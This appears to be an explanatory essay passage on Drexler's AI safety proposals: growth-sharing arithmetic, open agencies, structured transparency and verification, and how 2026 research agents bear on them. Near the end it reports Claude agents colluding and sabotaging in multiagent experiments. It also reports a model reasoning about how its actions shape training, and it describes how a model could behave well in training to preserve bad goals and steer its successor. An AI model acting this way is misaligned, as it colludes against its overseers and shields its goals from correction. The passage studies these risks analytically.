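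He assumed, for illustration, that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. Suppose that two rivals each hold half of everything and that the total then grows a thousandfold. A rival that keeps its half gains

ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

Seizing the other half as well would double its holdings once more and add only

ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

Drexler made the point with graphs, but the calculation can also include the risk of failure. If a failed attempt to take everything leaves the attacker with only what it has today, it gives up a fair share worth 6.9 for a chance at 7.6, so it needs a better than 91 per cent chance of success. With growth of just 50 per cent, a fair share is worth ln 1.5, about 0.4, and taking everything is worth ln 3, about 1.1, so a 37 per cent chance is enough.

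The second half is worth ln 2 in both cases. Growth makes greed less attractive only because the rivals have more to lose in a fight, so they have to choose before the growth happens. Drexler acknowledges something close to this in his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which shares the talk's title. He writes that one decision about the whole expansion is different from a series of small decisions along the way. Governments that wait and see could therefore face the less favourable calculation repeatedly.

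This is one reason Drexler wants the planning to start early. Officials won't discuss thousandfold growth because it sounds like science fiction to them, so he suggests that experts outside government begin with milder prospects, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. They would look for policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Governments would then have worked-out alternatives when AI gives them what he calls a "hard shove" and their existing plans stop making sense.

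But rivals also care about status. In Drexler's example, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That suits people who are content with their rank, but growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't help a country overtake its rival. Suppose each side values its lead, measured as the logarithm of its holdings divided by the other's, as much as its wealth. Taking 90 per cent of the enlarged total instead of half then adds about 0.6 for wealth and 2.2 for the lead, and the minimum chance of success needed to justify the attempt falls from 92 per cent to 71 per cent. In the 2024 essay, Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem.

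Fear of attack is even harder to include in the calculation. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a country that fears losing everything will hardly think about the extra 0.7. It may be happy with half and still strike first because it expects its rival to, which Miller calls first-strike instability. A thousandfold increase in resources would also pay for a great many weapons. Within a society, Miller looks to contracts, escrow and the rule of law to overcome this instability. Nuclear powers have no court above them, so for them he and his co-authors point to arrangements such as mutual defence pacts.

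Drexler's solution is to build defences that can repel an attack but are useless for launching one. He claims that these could keep even very unequal powers safe from each other, though in the essay he only states this conclusion and defers the argument. Each side would also need a way to check that the other's defences were purely defensive, without revealing all its own secrets in return.

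## 2022 to 2026: language models, open agencies and structured transparency

In February 2019, a month after Drexler's report appeared and three months before the salon, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. Its successors could translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions without developers building a separate system for each task. Such a system is usually called a **foundation model**, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks.

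By 2023, even readers who agreed with much of the report thought it had missed the savings from adapting one general model to many tasks. It had given them the impression that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. One critic used invented figures to show how wasteful that would be. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies work through them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost about $1.1 trillion.

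If costs follow this pattern, almost every task could become automatable soon after the first one does, the kind of lump Hanson thought unlikely. Only a few companies could afford to compete, though the critic thought they would at least be easier to control. Most of the AI in use would also descend from a few base models, so a flaw in one of them could appear throughout the economy. The critic still expected specialised models to survive, because big general ones cost more to run and a translator doesn't need the breadth of a chief executive.

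Foundation models pose a further problem for Drexler's safety argument. A translator trained from scratch could not plan a burglary, because it would never have learned how. But the training data of a foundation model instructed to translate probably included a good deal about burglary. The model keeps to translation only because of its training, its prompt and its operators' limits on what it can access.

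### Drexler's second look

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology was now providing many of them. He didn't think this hurt the CAIS model much, since developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs and generality had made that easier. By 2025, he was arguing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

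Drexler kept several of his claims unchanged. He thought the separation between learning and acting was stronger than before, because language models learn an enormous amount from text without doing anything in the world. They also provided the model of human approval he had wanted in 2019. Researchers had begun to use language models to write training data for other language models and to give them feedback, which is recursive technology improvement on a small scale.

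Drexler's concessions were mostly about agents. In 2019, he had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a range of services, because its builders would have to combine so many abilities in one system. Language models did combine them, and he now thought this had weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he expected people to develop them. He also had a new worry, which was that a language model may have no goals of its own but can play a character that does. A model playing a would-be conqueror could do what a conqueror does, even though a rational system in its position would have no reason to.

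### Open agencies

In the same year, Drexler proposed the **open agency**, a design for using such models on large projects. Separate AI components propose, criticise and carry out plans, while people choose among them.

Suppose a coastal town has £40 million to spend on flood protection over ten years. The council writes down what it wants and sets limits, such as keeping the harbour open. Several models then draft plans independently. One proposes a sea wall, another proposes a restored salt marsh with a low wall behind it, and a third proposes pumps and a fund to buy out the most exposed houses. Models assigned to look for faults find that the sea wall would cut off the supply of sand to the next village's beach and that the pumps depend on a power line that floods. The planning models revise their drafts, and the council receives a shortlist with the costs and remaining objections.

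The councillors choose the marsh. Other systems carry out the plan in pieces, each with its own budget and deadline. One commissions a seabed survey for at most £200,000, due by the end of March. Another drafts the construction contract, which a town official has to sign. After the first winter, a separate monitoring system reports that the marsh has trapped half as much silt as forecast, so the council asks for revised plans.

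Drexler intends this design for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which people already organise this way. He doesn't recommend it for driving a car or playing a board game, where a single fast agent may work well and do no harm. One large model could in principle fill all the roles in different sessions, so the design can accommodate foundation models.

A lasting goal can give an agent a reason to resist correction. In an open agency, the goal is part of the request, and a council that changes its mind sends a different request. Plans also have to be clear enough for other components to carry out, which gives people a chance to read them and reject any they can't follow. One commenter on the proposal replied that a readable plan can still be deceptive, so developers would also need to examine the inner workings of the model that wrote it. The commenter also pointed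 out that the builders of a single agent could give it a budget and make it write out its plans.

The council's choice also gives it less control than one might expect. Picking one plan out of N supplies at most

log₂ N

bits of information about what the chooser wants. A council that picks from eight plans supplies three bits. If it could somehow read four billion plans it would supply 32, while a single plan a few pages long contains tens of thousands. So nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from the models. The commenter who made this calculation recommended putting the effort into repeated feedback, since a thousand comparisons between pairs of drafts can supply up to a thousand bits. Drexler's design has room for this, but it would take far more of the councillors' time.

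A system can also fail when every part behaves well. Suppose the town's planning models learn from which plans the council adopts, and councillors prefer plans with visible results before the next election. The models gradually propose more walls and fewer drains. The critics find few faults because each wall is sound, the builders keep to their budgets, and the monitors report truthfully on the walls. After ten years, the town floods from its sewers. No component aimed to neglect the drains, so changing one component's goal would not have fixed the problem.

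Some experimental evidence now supports this worry. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of the company's Claude agents showed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants. But it also observes that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined result, and struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is encouraging for Drexler, because an open agency relies on the first kind of relationship. However, that kind of relationship would not have helped the town, where every request and result was in order.

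### Learning one fact and nothing else

Rival governments need a way to check on each other without giving away their secrets. Drexler's answer is **structured transparency**, arrangements that let a party learn or verify an agreed fact without seeing the rest of the data. He suggested the name, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) develops a general account of it. The practice is much older than the name. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show a guard that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

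Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- **Input privacy** lets somebody process information without seeing it, as an envelope lets the post office deliver a letter unread.
- **Output privacy** prevents the recipient from working back from the result to facts the sender wanted to keep. For a letter, this means leaving those facts out.
- **Input verification** shows that the information comes from the right source, like a signature.
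- **Output verification** shows that the processing went as agreed, like an unbroken wax seal.
- **Flow governance** determines who controls the arrangement. In their example, the letter travels in a safe and only the recipient knows the combination.

Three obstacles make this difficult in ordinary life. Anyone who shares information loses control over copies of it. Facts also come in bundles, so a driver who shows a licence to prove her age also reveals her address. A trusted inspector can avoid both problems, but then somebody has to oversee the inspector. Trask and colleagues think that cryptography and related methods can greatly reduce the bundling and oversight problems, but that nothing can fully solve the copying problem.

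Nuclear disarmament provides a good example. Suppose that two countries agree to dismantle a certain type of warhead. The inspector needs to know that the object on the bench is genuine, but an ordinary scan would reveal its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a way round this in 2014, which Trask and colleagues cite as a case of arms control borrowing from cryptography. Neutrons pass through the object to a bank of detectors, which count them. Before the test, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count of

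N − w,

where w is the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through to that detector and N is a total both sides have agreed. If the object lets x neutrons through, the detector ends on

N − w + x.

A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to N, apart from random variation, and the inspector sees a blank image. If N is 5,000 and w is 1,800 for one detector, its starting count is 3,200. A decoy that lets 2,600 neutrons through to that detector brings its count to 5,800.

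The host might cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the decoy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead. A host that has rigged one set avoids detection only if the coin falls in its favor, and the chance of that happening in five rounds out of five is 1 in 32.

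The inspector learns only that the two objects match. This is an achievement, but it depends on having a reference warhead that both sides know is genuine, and it can't reveal warheads in an undeclared bunker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the second problem as general, because a country can show what it has much more easily than what it doesn't have. The report still says that verifying AI agreements may be workable.

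*Security without dystopia* (Drexler 2024) extends the idea from weapons inspections to surveillance. Drexler wants governments to be able to detect bioterrorism or a rogue AI system without watching everyone. His tools include software that blacks out parts of a record, limits on the number and kind of questions an investigator can ask, and access that requires several parties to agree. AI could then search for patterns in material that no person reads, under rules about what it may report.

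Drexler recognises reliability and trust as serious difficulties. Suppose an AI system screens a million orders for laboratory supplies, ten of them from terrorists, and judges 99 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent orders correctly. It will probably flag nine or all ten of the terrorists' orders, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. Somebody then has to open the innocent customers' records or ignore most of the alarms.

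Trust is even harder between governments. If one of them supplies the inspection software, the other will suspect that the software reports more than a yes or no. Cryptography can prove that a program ran as agreed, but not that the camera was pointing at the right building.

An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, discusses Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because a state that opens up enough to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where to attack. Structured transparency is a direct response to this problem. But according to the analysis, some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint. Better inspections can't make a country want an agreement if it expects to win that race.

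### The hypercapable world

Drexler replies that no country can justifiably expect to win. He argues this in his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles from two years of his newsletter. The AI model Claude picked out and summarised the core ideas of the series, and Drexler directed the revisions and edited the result.

The essay starts from the claim that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. This resource provides "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. A hypercapable world has a vast amount of it. Drexler expects people to direct this capacity through arrangements like the open agency, in which some systems look for faults in others. Trust would then rest on the whole structure, and no single component would be critical. He accepts that AI systems may still game their objectives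 or deceive their developers, but he regards these as engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of high capability.

The same capacity could make everyone so rich that gaining a larger share matters less, which is the Paretotopian argument, and it could let rival states build defences quickly enough to make attack pointless. No government can know how fast algorithms will improve, what its rivals have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. Drexler thinks this uncertainty will last until it is too late to change course, so he considers betting everything on dominance a mistake. He doesn't expect leaders to agree yet, so here too he wants analysts to prepare cooperative plans in advance.

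The argument from uncertainty is weaker than he makes it sound. A government unsure whether it can win is also unsure whether its rival can, and fear of losing is a common reason for joining a race. Uncertainty favours cooperation only if each side also believes that the other will stop, which brings back the problems of verification.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic critic who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade, writes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that people who dismiss Drexler's ideas have usually misread them, but warns that the writing is abstract and dense. He also lists questions Drexler says little about: when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agent systems; what follows if models become so large that only a few companies can compete; which effects of AI will come first; how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong; and which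 actions or research would help most.

The first two questions are close to objections that Gwern and the foundation-model critic had already raised, so Drexler has had time to answer them. Cotton-Barratt partly excuses the gaps by explaining that Drexler is showing readers what they could build. He isn't predicting how people will build AI, nor quite prescribing how they should. This is useful, but it makes the framework hard to test, because events can't refute a claim that something is possible. Events can bear on one claim that Drexler does make, which is that AI has been moving in his direction, towards systems with many components and agents that work on bounded tasks.

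### Research agents in 2026

AI research is the best test of Drexler's 2019 argument, because he predicted that automation would take over the field task by task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

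This is the uneven, piecemeal process Drexler described, and it does not require any system to rewrite itself. It is still some way from full automation. If a project consisted of five such tasks and the agents' successes were independent, the agents would finish it without help about 2 per cent of the time.

The figures don't show that this route is safe. Drexler argued in 2019 that people could oversee fast AI research without slowing it down. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published an earlier account of this work in September.

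Anthropic has gone further in coordinating many agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic says in its announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the proof took 30 hours.

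In one respect, this is an ideal case for Drexler, because nobody has to trust any of the thousand agents about mathematics. The checker rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it, and people only have to make sure it checked the right theorem. But flood defences have no such checker, and neither do most of the decisions for which he recommends open agencies. The agents also all ran the same model, while his argument against collusion relies on varied models. Anthropic applied several layers of safety controls to the team, so it evidently didn't consider the division of labour enough protection.

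### Do the parts have a stake?

Drexler's confidence in such arrangements depends partly on the goals of their components. He argues in the *Framework* that evolution built self-preservation into animals, whereas developers train AI models to perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. He says a model can reason very well about self-preservation without being organised around it.

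*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) complicates this. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In transcripts from routine tests of the Chinese language model GLM-5.3, they found that the model occasionally reasoned that its developers might train on its present actions, and that a bad action now could make similar ones more likely later. It took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to reason this way, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

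In the examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so the finding doesn't show that it has a hidden agenda. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, which fits Drexler's view that such behaviour comes from training and isn't an inevitable part of intelligence. But they point out that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well during training so that training doesn't change those goals.

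This would weaken one of Drexler's safeguards against collusion, the use of fixed versions that carry no memory from one problem to the next. Developers often train the next version of a system on records of what the last one did, much as the publisher's complaints about solvents were used to train a new translator. A model that reasons about this process can influence its successor without any memory or secret message, by choosing its actions for their effect on that training. Højmark and Newman therefore urge developers to look for this kind of reasoning throughout training, because it may already have shaped the finished model by the time they test it.
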